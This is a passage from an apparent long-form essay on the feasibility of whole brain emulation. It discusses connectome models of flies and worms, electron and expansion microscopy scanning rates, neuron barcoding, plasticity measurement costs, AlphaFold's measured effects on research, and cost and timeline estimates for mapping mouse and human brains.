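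Eon says the results don't prove that structure is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. Better maps could replace some of the shortcuts. The connectome that Eon used covers only the brain, so it doesn't show how the output neurons reach the muscles. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system that appeared in *Nature* in June 2026. The map suggests that local circuits control much of the fly's behaviour, which a model with a few central commands would miss.

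### A fair test of the wiring

Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suggests checking whether a randomly wired brain could produce the same behaviour. Shiu and colleagues had run a similar check on their brain model. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths.

However, they had chosen 0.275 to make the real wiring work, and they used the same value for the shuffled brains. Liu argues that comparisons like this can favour the real wiring, and tests this in a model of the mushroom body, the region where flies learn which smells predict reward or punishment. Liu compares the real wiring with a version that shuffles which Kenyon cells, the region's main cells, connect to which outputs.

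When Liu tuned the unknown values for the real wiring and reused them for the shuffled version, the real wiring scored 0.09 higher on remembering smells. The difference was the same when Liu tuned each version separately. But when Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from real flies, the shuffled version scored 0.09 higher.

The result depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belong to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Since real flies do learn, Liu concludes that the model is missing something.

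Other findings held up however Liu did the tuning. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning, and a circuit that tracks the direction of the fly's head needed its real wiring. So a connectome explains some of what a circuit does, but a modeller can't tell which conclusions to trust without measuring more than the wiring.

### How the problem fits the five conditions

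Researchers have no standard task for predicting neural activity from wiring. Randi and colleagues predicted responses to stimulation, Shiu and colleagues mostly predicted whether a neuron affects feeding, and Lappalainen and colleagues predicted what visual neurons prefer. The worm atlas comes closest to providing a standard task, because anyone can use the wiring to predict how every other neuron will respond when a chosen neuron is stimulated.

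The number of examples is a bigger problem. AlphaFold learned from about 140,000 protein structures. Complete connectomes exist for only a few worms and flies, and only one zebrafish has both a wiring map and a brain-wide recording. Counting each pair of neurons as an example gives a much larger total, but the 23,433 pairs in the worm atlas all come from one species, whose wiring is nearly the same in every animal. A network trained on them could learn how worms work without learning a rule that applies to flies.

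Nobody runs a blind contest either. Shiu and colleagues tested many new predictions in living flies, which is better evidence than fitting old results, but they chose the circuits and scored the predictions themselves. A laboratory could organise something like CASP by stimulating neurons in a mapped animal and withholding the responses until modellers had submitted their predictions.

Partial results are already useful, even without a complete emulation. Biologists have used the model by Shiu and colleagues to find neurons that control walking. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses wiring to predict that six types of fly neuron detect the orientation of what the fly sees. Experimenters can now check this prediction.

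The most serious doubt is whether a wiring map contains enough information to build a working model. The fly's feeding circuit suggests that synapse counts and signs are enough for some simple reflexes, but the worm's neuropeptides and the opposite versions of T4c suggest that they aren't enough in general. More training can't recover information that the input lacks.

Researchers could give a program a map that also includes neuropeptides and their receptors. Most of the 53 pairs of worm neurons that seem to communicate without synapses have matching neuropeptides and receptors, so the map would show at least that a signal was possible. Experiments would still have to measure its strength and timing, unless a program could learn to predict them from animals in which researchers had measured both.

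## Scanning tissue and measuring how synapses change

A program can't learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour until someone has measured that structure. For a mammal, this means scanning hundreds of cubic millimetres of brain finely enough to see every synapse, and the largest scans so far cover about one cubic millimetre. Building an emulation that learns also requires measuring how synapses change over time, which a scan of a dead brain can't do.

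### Slices under an electron microscope

An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 200 to 300 nanometres apart, and the thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide. Electrons have a much shorter wavelength than light, so an electron microscope can show the membranes between neighbouring axons. But it can image only a surface or a very thin slice, so researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick. At 40 nanometres, a block one millimetre deep yields 25,000 slices, and losing one leaves a gap in the trace of every axon that passed through it. Some microscopes avoid loose slices by imaging the top of the block, shaving that layer off and imaging the next.

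Automation has made scanning tissue much faster. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes his plan to extend the technology to other areas of biology.

In *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025) calculate how long different microscopes would need for whole brains. In one project, six automated electron microscopes imaged a cubic millimetre in six months, or about 0.028 cubic millimetres per microscope each month. A newer design at Princeton should manage about 0.3, because it sweeps the beam over nine areas before the stage has to move. For a mouse brain, which they round to 500 cubic millimetres, one of these microscopes would need

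500 / 0.3 ≈ 1,670 months, or about 140 years.

Two hundred microscopes, costing about $100 million, could image a mouse brain in eight months if they never stopped. The designers expect them to run 65% of the time, so the scan would take about a year. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so the same microscopes would need almost 1,700 years even without stopping. Money is therefore the main obstacle to imaging a mouse brain, but imaging a human brain needs a much faster method.

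### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy makes the tissue bigger so that a light microscope can see the details. A team at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria and Google developed a version called LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, describe the procedure:

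1. They pump a fixative through a mouse's blood vessels, cut the brain into slices 50 micrometres thick, and add chemicals that let the proteins attach to a gel.

2. A gel forms throughout the slice. Heat and detergent loosen the tissue, and in water the gel swells to about four times its original width.

3. They can now add antibodies that mark particular proteins. A second gel holds the sample at its new size while a third forms inside it. The third gel then swells, bringing the sample to about 16 times its original width.

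4. A fluorescent dye binds to proteins of every kind, which makes the cells stand out from the gaps between them, and a standard light microscope takes the images.

Swelling improves the microscope's resolution from 280 nanometres to about 280 / 16 ≈ 18. The drawback is that the sample's volume grows by a factor of about 16³, or 4,000, and the microscope has to image all of it. The team imaged 0.00095 cubic millimetres of cortex, measured before swelling, in 6.5 hours. At that rate:

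- One cubic millimetre takes 6.5 / 0.00095 ≈ 6,840 hours, or 9.4 months.
- A mouse brain takes 500 × 6,840 ≈ 3.4 million hours, or 390 years.
- A human brain takes 1,200,000 × 6,840 ≈ 8.2 billion hours, or 940,000 years.

That is about a third of the Princeton microscope's projected speed, but Tavakoli and colleagues hadn't optimised for speed. Collins and colleagues expect large gains from light-sheet microscopes, which light up a whole plane of the sample. The fastest one they consider images a layer, dissolves it with ultraviolet light, then images the next. Its developers used it on tissue expanded to twice its original width, and the images were too coarse to show some dendrites and synapses. The figures below therefore assume tissue expanded to 4.5 times its original width.

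| Method | Evidence for its speed | Mouse brain, one microscope | Human brain, one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope (six-microscope project) | Imaged 1 mm³ | 1,500 years | 3.6 million years |
| Electron microscope (Princeton) | Projection | 140 years | 333,000 years |
| LICONN | Imaged about 0.001 mm³ | 390 years | 940,000 years |
| Light sheet with 4.5-fold expansion | Hypothetical combination | 4.7 years | 11,400 years |

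The 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition estimates that scanning a human brain with LICONN would take 900,000 scope-years, close to the figure above. One scope-year is one microscope running for a year. The estimate falls to 16,000 scope-years if we assume that engineers could combine LICONN's gels with optics like those of ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet microscope that is 56 times faster. These figures are rough because the author wrote the memo with an AI model, which drafted most of the appendices.

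Collins and colleagues left ExA-SPIM out of their comparison because it is too coarse. Its voxels are at best 1,000 nanometres wide and 2,500 deep. Even after 16-fold swelling, each would cover about 62 by 156 nanometres of the original tissue, which is wider than the thinnest axons. The estimate of 16,000 scope-years therefore depends on optics that are fast and much sharper than ExA-SPIM's.

The memo also gives a figure of 80 scope-years for an electron microscope scan of a mouse brain. Its wording suggests that someone has already done this, but nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution by any method.

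Even with faster microscopes, researchers would have to cut up an expanded human brain to image it, because at 24 times its original width it would be more than 3.5 metres long. In early 2025, Collins and colleagues knew of no proper way to section tissue before or after expansion. Tavakoli and colleagues have since reported a partial solution. They image the top layer of a gel, slice most of it off and image the next layer with some overlap, so that software can match the two exactly. After 12 rounds, they had covered a depth of 0.2 millimetres and could follow neurons across the joins.

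Narrow AI helps most after the microscope has taken the images. One network compresses electron microscope images up to 128-fold without significantly worsening the later segmentation. This matters because images of a mouse brain take up about 86 petabytes even at a fairly coarse 18 nanometres per voxel.

### Measurements a network can replace

In LICONN, a neural network already replaces some antibody imaging. Each extra antibody colour adds imaging time, so Tavakoli and colleagues trained the network to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins, bassoon and SHANK2, from the general protein stain. The training labels came from antibody images of about 13,650 synapses, so nobody had to label the synapses by hand. On tissue outside the training set, the predictions located complete excitatory synapses with an F1 score of 0.92, about as good as using the antibodies.

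This is a small version of what AlphaFold did. Excitatory synapses look much alike, so a network trained on thousands of them can predict proteins that nobody stained. But these two proteins are found at almost every excitatory synapse, so predicting them shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are.

The same approach can't supply an individual's wiring. AlphaFold could infer a protein's shape from its evolutionary relatives, but a person's learned connections depend on that person's experiences, and no archive of other brains contains them. Scanning therefore meets one of the five conditions, that the answer be recoverable from the input, only if the input is an image of that particular brain.

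A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, because 2³⁶ is about 69 billion. Listing the receiving neuron for each of 100 trillion synapses would therefore take

100 trillion × 36 / 8 = 450 terabytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte. That is too small to list the brain's connections, but the genome can contain rules for growing them, and a short rule can produce a large pattern.

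One objection is that if genes and cell types determine most of the wiring, a program could learn those rules from a few mapped brains and generate the rest. Every worm has nearly the same connections, which supports this idea. Someone who wants to study how a typical mouse brain works, or test a drug on it, may not need any particular mouse's memories.

Mammals look less predictable. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that two neurons' closeness is only a weak guide to whether they connect. On one dendrite in the hippocampus, they found 303 synapses from 284 different axons, and 267 of those axons made just one synapse each. A rule based on cell types might predict how many synapses such a dendrite receives, but it would have trouble predicting which axons they come from. (The count doesn't show how much of this pattern is learned and how much is chance during development. Either way, a genome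 wouldn't reveal it.)

Typical wiring may also fail to produce typical behaviour. Suppose one mouse has learned that a smell means food, so the smell's connection to its "approach" neurons has a strength of 1 and the connection to its "avoid" neurons has a strength of 0. Another mouse has learned that the smell means danger and has the opposite strengths. Averaging the two mice would give both connections a strength of 0.5, producing an animal with no preference. Choosing each connection at random from one mouse or the other could produce an animal that tries to approach and avoid the smell at once.

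A generic emulation could avoid this by starting with a newborn's wiring and learning for itself. It would then need accurate rules for plasticity, which are even harder to measure than wiring. Researchers would also need several complete maps to learn what typical wiring looks like, and nobody has a complete map for any mammal. A generic emulation would also be no use to anyone who wants to copy a trusted person's judgement.

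### Barcodes that make tracing easier

Better measurements can also make neurons easier for software to trace. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an electron microscope map of about 1,500 mouse cells needed more than a million human corrections, or roughly 700 per cell, compared with about 21 per neuron in the fruit fly. Because slices were lost, the mouse project also had to reconstruct parts of its cubic millimetre of tissue separately.

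Their own method, PRISM, gives each neuron a label that software can recognise. The team, led by the non-profit E11 Bio, injected a mouse's hippocampus with viruses carrying genes for 18 small protein tags. Each neuron took up a random mix of these genes and made the matching tags throughout its branches. After the mouse died, the researchers swelled the tissue to five times its width and stained it in several rounds to see which tags each branch contained. Recording each tag as present or absent gives a barcode of 18 ones and zeros, with 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations.

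Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, compare ordinary tracing to navigating a subway map printed in black and white. Barcodes help distinguish neurons the way colours distinguish subway lines. If an axon disappears into a damaged patch and two axons come out the other side, the software can choose the one with the matching barcode.

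Park and colleagues found that with PRISM, their software could trace a labelled neuron eight times as far before making an error as it could with a single fluorescent protein. It could also reconnect branches across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. The baseline was single-colour light microscopy, so the result doesn't show how PRISM compares with the best tracing of electron microscope images. The test also covered only neurons that had taken up the tags.

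For a whole mouse brain, 18 tags would be too few. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so about 270 of them would share each barcode, even if the viruses spread the combinations evenly. Software could often tell these neurons apart by location, but long axons from different regions mix. Having more barcodes than neurons would require at least 27 tags, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. More tags also mean more staining and imaging.

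Barcodes might also allow coarser scans. PRISM's voxels cover about 40 times as much tissue as LICONN's, which should make scanning much faster. But the PRISM team recorded 23 channels, 18 for the tags and five for synaptic proteins, and this takes back much of the time saved. Collins and colleagues found no good measurements of how much resolution barcodes can replace.

The pilot covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres. In December 2024, *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) set a goal of increasing the volume about tenfold every year and predicted that a mouse connectome could be possible within five years. Five tenfold increases would bring the volume to 1,000 cubic millimetres, enough for a mouse brain, but the team would have to achieve all five. To apply PRISM to a person, doctors would need to deliver the genes to nearly every neuron before death,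 because neurons have to make the tags while they are alive.

### Synapses that change over seconds and weeks

Even a perfect scan shows each synapse at only one moment. A living brain keeps changing, and the memo's author separates the changes by how long they take:

| Timescale | What happens |
|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Neurons respond to their inputs and spike, without any lasting change |
| Hundreds of milliseconds to seconds | A recently active synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker |
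| Minutes to hours | Synapses change strength in ways that can last |
| Days to weeks | Synapses form and disappear, which changes the wiring itself |

Biologists understand the fastest processes best. The slower ones involve more of the cell's machinery, including enzymes that activate one another, genes that switch on, and newly made proteins.

A program that learned the rules of plasticity would have to estimate something like

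w(t + T) = F(w(t), s, a, c)

where w is a synapse's strength, s is the molecular state of the two cells, a is their activity over the period T, and c is the chemical environment, including hormones. Each training example needs the strength before and after, along with everything that happened in between. A high-resolution scan gives one of the two strengths and destroys the synapse. Researchers can follow a few labelled synapses in a living animal with a light microscope, but not at the resolution needed to see their molecular contents.

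Comparing trained animals with untrained ones only partly solves the problem. It could work in worms, whose neurons match from one animal to the next, but in mice it shows only how synapses differ on average, not how any particular synapse changed.

Mistakes in the rules for how synapses change could matter a great deal. The memo points out that benzodiazepines impair memory formation and that sleep loss disrupts the process that makes memories last. By contrast, people who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal at first and then drift, like someone on a drug that gradually changes how they learn and feel. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody has an emulation good enough to test it on.

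### The price of a training set

Researchers could collect examples from neurons grown in dishes. In the memo's procedure, they turn stem cells into a chosen type of neuron, wait one to three months for it to mature, stimulate it, fix it after a set time, and measure its molecules. Each measurement would cost about $30 to $100 in supplies and imaging.

| Measurements | Microscopes | Cell-culture systems | Cost of a one-year campaign |
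|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 5 | about $100 million |
| 100 million | 6,000 | 500 | $5–10 billion |

These figures come from an appendix written mostly by an AI model, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor. Still, at $100, an example would cost a thousandth of Jumper's estimate for a protein structure, and a million examples would cost far less than the Protein Data Bank did.

Nobody knows whether a million measurements would be enough. Suppose there are 1,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each in ten starting states, with ten patterns of stimulation, at ten points in time. That takes a million measurements. If two more factors matter, such as a hormone and the activity of neighbouring cells, and each has ten levels, the total rises to 100 million. If the rules are regular, a network could learn them from a fraction of these combinations, as AlphaFold did with proteins,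 but it would fail if every combination behaved differently.

Plasticity could at least become a well-defined prediction task. Laboratories could agree on a list of inputs and outputs, withhold some of the results, and run a blind contest. Partial results would interest anyone studying memory or drug side effects. But a neuron in a dish is isolated from the rest of the animal, so plasticity rules learned there might carry over imperfectly to a living brain. Cell biologists found a similar limit when a gene's effect in one cell line imperfectly predicted its effect in another.

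### Simulating the molecules

Computer simulations could also generate the examples by tracking individual molecules as they move and react inside a synapse, using reaction rates that biochemists have measured. A simulated neuron can be examined at every moment, unlike a fixed one, so the memo estimates that each run could be worth 10 to 100 laboratory measurements.

The memo takes its starting point from a 2025 simulation of one group of reactions in a single dendritic spine, the small bump on a dendrite where many synapses sit. Simulating ten seconds took about 2,400 processor-core hours. Plasticity lasts 100 to 1,000 times longer than that, and a fuller set of reactions would multiply the work by another 10 to 100. One useful run would therefore take

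2,400 × 1,000 ≈ 2 million to 2,400 × 100,000 ≈ 240 million core-hours.

Moving the calculation to graphics processors might lower the price to between $20,000 and $2 million per run. Even if each run replaced 100 laboratory measurements, it would cost at least twice as much as the measurements.

Better algorithms could change this, and a network trained on a modest number of detailed simulation runs might learn to produce the same results much faster. An accurate simulator would then supply the training data, as the rules of Go did for DeepMind. But simulating the physics never worked well enough for proteins, and there is no archive of plasticity experiments for a network to learn from instead.

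### Learning in the elephantnose fish

One small circuit shows what researchers can do when they know both the wiring and how the synapses change. The African elephantnose fish finds prey in murky water by sensing electric fields, but the electric pulses it emits interfere with this sense. A brain region called the electrosensory lobe learns to predict and cancel the interference so that signals from outside stand out.

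Biologists already knew that some cells in the circuit change their connections quickly and others slowly, but not how the two kinds work together. In September 2026, a team led from Columbia University published an electron microscope map of the circuit in *Nature*. According to the Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* (2026), the map showed that the lobe always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. Salomon Muller, one of the lead researchers, says that the fast cells are more vulnerable to random noise, while the slow ones provide stability.

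A simple learning rule (much simpler than the real circuit) shows why both would be useful. After each pulse, a cell moves its prediction p part of the way towards the interference x that it has just received:

p_new = p + η(x − p)

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the fish's interference suddenly changes to a new, steady level. A fast cell with η = 0.5 removes 97% of its error in five pulses, while a slow cell with η = 0.05 needs about 68. But random noise also moves the prediction, adding variance equal to η/(2 − η) times the variance of the noise. This is 33% for the fast cell and less than 3% for the slow cell. A circuit with only one kind of cell would either keep adjusting to noise, if the cells were fast, or adapt too late, if they were slow.

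The wiring map couldn't have revealed the learning rates, because a fast synapse and a slow one can look the same in a single image. Those came from earlier experiments on living tissue. Knowing the rule for one situation also doesn't guarantee that a model will work in another. Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, found that the fish's cancellation keeps working when the fish changes how often it emits pulses, and they had to build a model of the circuit to explain how.

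After decades of study, scientists know what this circuit predicts and when its predictions are wrong. They know neither for most of the mouse cortex, so a map of the cortex would leave many more possible learning rules to choose between.

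## How much a field speeds up when one stage is solved

Even if software could trace neurons perfectly tomorrow, researchers would still have to scan the tissue, record from living animals and measure how synapses change, so emulation would arrive sooner, but perhaps not much sooner. AlphaFold can help check this kind of guess, because biologists have had free predicted structures for nearly every known protein since 2022, and economists have measured how biologists used them.

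### What biologists did with free structures

DeepMind released about 350,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and expanded the collection to more than 200 million a year later. In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) followed 530,495 proteins that had entered a curated database before 2017. For each protein, they counted the new experimental structures that laboratories added to the Protein Data Bank from 2017 to 2025.

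Nearly every protein got a prediction, so there was no untouched group to compare with. But some predictions were much better than others. Mohnen and Gans measured each protein's coverage, the share of its residues for which AlphaFold's confidence score was at least 70. The average was 87%, though some proteins had almost no usable prediction. If AlphaFold changed what laboratories did, well-covered proteins should have changed more after the release than poorly covered ones. In outline, they fitted

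log(expected new structures) = αₚ + λₜ + β × after × coverage + controls

where αₚ is the usual level of interest in protein p, λₜ is anything that affected all proteins in year t, and "after" is 1 from 2022 onwards and 0 before. The controls cover seven other traits, such as a protein's length and how many structures and papers it already had, in case these began to matter more or less after 2021.

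A fully covered protein gained 41% more new structures than it would have with no coverage. Among proteins that already had a structure, full coverage increased follow-up structures by 64%. Very few proteins have no coverage, so it's more realistic to compare the best-covered quarter with the worst-covered quarter. Their coverage differs by 0.39, which corresponds to 14% more new structures and 21% more follow-ups.

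Laboratories did not solve first structures for proteins at a higher rate after AlphaFold. About 0.2% of unsolved proteins got a first structure in any year, and the estimated rate for fully covered proteins was 31% lower. Mohnen and Gans treat this drop cautiously because a test with a fake release date in 2016 also found a decline, so part of the drop began before AlphaFold.

The first structures that laboratories did solve moved closer to familiar territory. Mohnen and Gans arranged proteins on a tree by the similarity of their sequences and measured D, the distance to the nearest protein solved before 2017. Full coverage changed the yearly chance of a first structure by about

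0.4 − 0.4D percentage points.

Proteins very close to a solved relative became more likely to get their first structure, while those with a D above 1 became less likely to. Most unsolved proteins have a D above 1.

The kinds of structures being deposited also changed. Structures showing a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, and those with a biologically relevant molecule attached rose by 22%. First structures from a sequence family fell by 49%, and entirely new folds fell by 62%. Later programs will learn from what laboratories deposit now, so they will have more examples of proteins changing shape and binding to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 handles badly, but fewer from unexplored families. A tracing program might similarly steer neuroscientists towards the mouse and fly tissue on which it already works well.

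### More structures, or different ones?

The method can't show whether the 41% reflects growth in the whole field, because λₜ removes any change common to all proteins. β would be positive even if laboratories had only switched from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones and produced no extra structures.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the overall rate of experimental structure determination had hardly changed. Solving a structure remained slow and expensive, but laboratories kept doing it and used AlphaFold to help. X-ray crystallographers can interpret their data faster if they start from a similar structure, which can be a predicted one. Among proteins with no solved relative, the share of structures that used such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), the National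 Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study.

The effect outside structural biology was larger. Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that had none. Papers on the unsolved proteins' function, role in disease and similar topics rose by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and by more than 35% by 2024. So the specialists who determine structures may have stayed near known proteins while other biologists moved towards neglected ones. Economists haven't settled which way AlphaFold shifts research, though. Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian that found structural biologists turning away from proteins AlphaFold predicts well. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) argue in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that AlphaFold can widen the range of research.

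An increase of 16 to 35% is valuable for a free database, but tiny compared with the drop in the cost of a structure from roughly $100,000 to almost nothing.

### Drugs, and the case for larger gains

Hill and Stein found no significant increase in published tests of whether small molecules bind to proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly supplied. Such tests are an early step in drug development, which many people expected to benefit most from AlphaFold because most drugs work by binding to a protein. The data is noisy and leaves out the many experiments that companies never publish.

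The lack of a known structure was probably not what held back drug development for these proteins. Before a company spends money on a target, biologists have to show that the protein matters in a disease, and a predicted structure alone isn't enough to show this. Even a promising molecule has to go through years of trials. Hill and Stein expect that more drug work may follow once the basic research catches up, and three years of data can't rule this out.

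Google DeepMind (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures, and that these tend to be less like known ones. It also reports that research linked to AlphaFold is twice as likely as typical work in structural biology to be cited in clinical articles. The figures come from the Innovation Growth Lab (2025), an innovation research group that linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, directly or indirectly. Google DeepMind supported the study, though the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods and the report.

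The 40% figure describes AlphaFold's users, who may have been more productive to begin with. Hill and Stein cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. The clinical result has a similar weakness, and a citation in a clinical article is still far from a treatment. Innovation Growth Lab itself calls the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research "moderate and mixed" in *AI and science are colliding*, and describes integration with existing methods as the bottleneck.

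### Why the slow stages take over

Let p be the share of a project's work that a new tool accelerates, and s the number of times faster the tool makes it. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the accelerated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p. Therefore

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run with extra processors. As s grows, the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − p) and can't exceed it. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and finding the structure of its target takes one of those years. Then p is 1/12, and a program that supplies the structure instantly makes the project only 1.09 times as fast.

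Speeding up several stages helps less than one might hope, because the gains don't multiply. If a project has ten equally long stages and nine of them become a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9. The unchanged stage then takes up more than 90% of the new total time.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same and that speeding up one stage doesn't help the others. AlphaFold's history suggests that projects often change, since crystallographers used its predictions to attempt different experiments instead of finishing early. The predictions also made some experiments easier. The formula still gives a good first estimate for a project with a fixed goal, such as mapping one brain.

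### A worked example: the mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a report on what it would take to map every connection in a mouse brain. Schons gives the report's main cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. PATHFINDER's developers project that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster with it.

| Millions of dollars | Low estimate | High estimate |
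|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 200 | 300 |
| Proofreading, original | 7,000 | 21,000 |
| Proofreading, divided by 84 | 83 | 250 |
| Total, original | 7,200 | 21,300 |
| Total, with faster proofreading | 283 | 550 |

The total cost falls by a factor of 25 in the low case and 39 in the high case. This is a far bigger gain than AlphaFold brought to drug development, because proofreading made up 97 to 99% of the original cost. A perfect tracing program, which would leave nothing to proofread, would save only another $83–250 million, or about 1% of the original proofreading cost. Better tracing also can't reduce the cost of imaging.

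The factor of 84 is an upper estimate, projected from one small piece of cortex. If proofreaders worked only 20 times faster on a whole brain, proofreading would cost $350 million to $1.05 billion, bringing the total to $550 million to $1.35 billion.

The starting figures are also uncertain. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that manual proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, while MoGen's developers assumed 300,000 when they estimated the labour saved. At $70,000 per person-year, the totals are $7 billion and $21 billion, the two ends of the range. If the total is 100,000 person-years, MoGen's synthetic neurons would save about 50 person-years instead of 157. Schons also gives a current price of about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading rodent tissue, which comes to $70 billion for 70 million neurons, more than three times Wellcome's upper figure.

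The table also leaves out aligning the images and running the automatic segmentation, which Payne puts at $400 million a year for two years in a breakdown adapted from the same report. Adding this $800 million raises the total after faster proofreading to about $1.1–1.35 billion and reduces the saving to a factor of 7 to 16. Alignment and segmentation, a small cost beside billions of dollars of proofreading, then become the largest cost. Payne expects more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper, so this may be another job for narrow AI. Keeping the raw images in cloud storage would cost over $1 billion more, unless the laboratory compressed them as they came in.

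Faster proofreading would cut the project's cost much more than its duration. Payne's breakdown allows five years for imaging, two for alignment and segmentation, and seven to fifteen for proofreading. If these stages ran one after another, the project would take 14 to 22 years. Schons gives up to 17 years, so some stages presumably overlap. If proofreading were 84 times faster, it would take only a month or two, but the project would still take just over seven years, making it two to three times as fast overall.

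A laboratory could use some of the saved money to finish sooner. The plan had 20 electron microscopes running for five years, so 100 could finish the imaging in one year. Imaging is easy to divide among machines, but more technicians would not shorten a step in which a chemical needs a week to soak into tissue.

Once proofreading is cheap, improving another stage brings the best returns. Schons thinks a full mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, well below the totals in the table. That estimate relies on expansion microscopy and protein barcodes as well as PATHFINDER, so imaging has to get cheaper too. The US National Institutes of Health has more modest official goals for its programme. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

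### From a connectome to an emulation

An emulation needs more than a connectome. According to Wellcome's summary, researchers would also have to map many smaller pieces of mouse brain in which they had recorded activity or labelled molecules, to get the most out of the complete map.

Schons gives rough dates and costs for entire emulations, based on technological trends and conversations with experts:

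| Brain | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or zebrafish larva | 2029–2034 | about $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | about $1 billion | 10 more years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years, 10 times the cost |

With these margins, a human emulation could arrive near the end of the century and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The mouse and human figures also assume that a smaller brain has already been emulated.

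They also depend on progress in proofreading and in measuring or inferring neural activity. Schons assumes that software will take over nearly all proofreading, which the results so far make plausible. The assumption about neural activity is much shakier. Microscopes can now record about a million cells 20 times a second. Recording all of a mouse's neurons 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second, about 700 times as many. Schons doesn't expect anyone to manage this soon, so modellers would have to infer most of a mammal's neural activity from structure and molecules. Models built from the fly's wiring have predicted activity in a few circuits, but nobody has done this for a whole mammalian brain.

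Schons estimates that a simple extrapolation from the mouse would put the cost of the first human connectome at about $100 billion. An entire emulation for tens of billions therefore requires mapping costs to keep falling after the mouse brain is mapped. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

Schons's estimates are for a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data, not a copy of a particular person. They also don't include a separate price for measuring plasticity, although Schons lists plasticity among the parts that any viable emulation must have. Preserving a trusted person's judgement would probably take longer and cost more than these estimates.

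If the connectome accounted for $300 million of the $1 billion for a mouse emulation, a program that made it free would cut the total cost by 30%, so the same money would pay for about 1.4 times as much work. A tool worth billions to people who want a wiring map would then be worth much less to people who want an emulation. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a reliable breakdown of the other costs.

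### What superintelligence couldn't hurry

Schons's doubts about how much AI can speed up emulation also concern people, who need years to learn the hands-on skills. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* sets that problem aside by imagining that superintelligent AI already exists. Tracing, proofreading and the design of experiments then take almost no time, and only the physical steps remain:

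| Step | Time | What takes so long |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Researchers must scan a brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour, probably more than once |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue |

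The steps mostly have to happen in this order. A mouse test means little until the rules for neurons are ready, and nobody would want to destroy a human brain with an untested method. Together the steps take 7 to 20 months, though the memo's summary gives about six months if everything works the first time and easily more than twelve otherwise. Cautious researchers might also want to test the method on a monkey before a person.

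Even so, the speed-up would be very large. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is a little over 20 years away. If superintelligence cut that wait to one year, the speed-up would be about 20, and by the formula AI would have to make around 95% of the work almost instant. The two estimates aren't for quite the same thing, since the memo's is for emulating a particular person and assumes some $10 billion of equipment.

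The shortest times depend on that equipment. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes. Factories would have to build them while the neurons were still growing.

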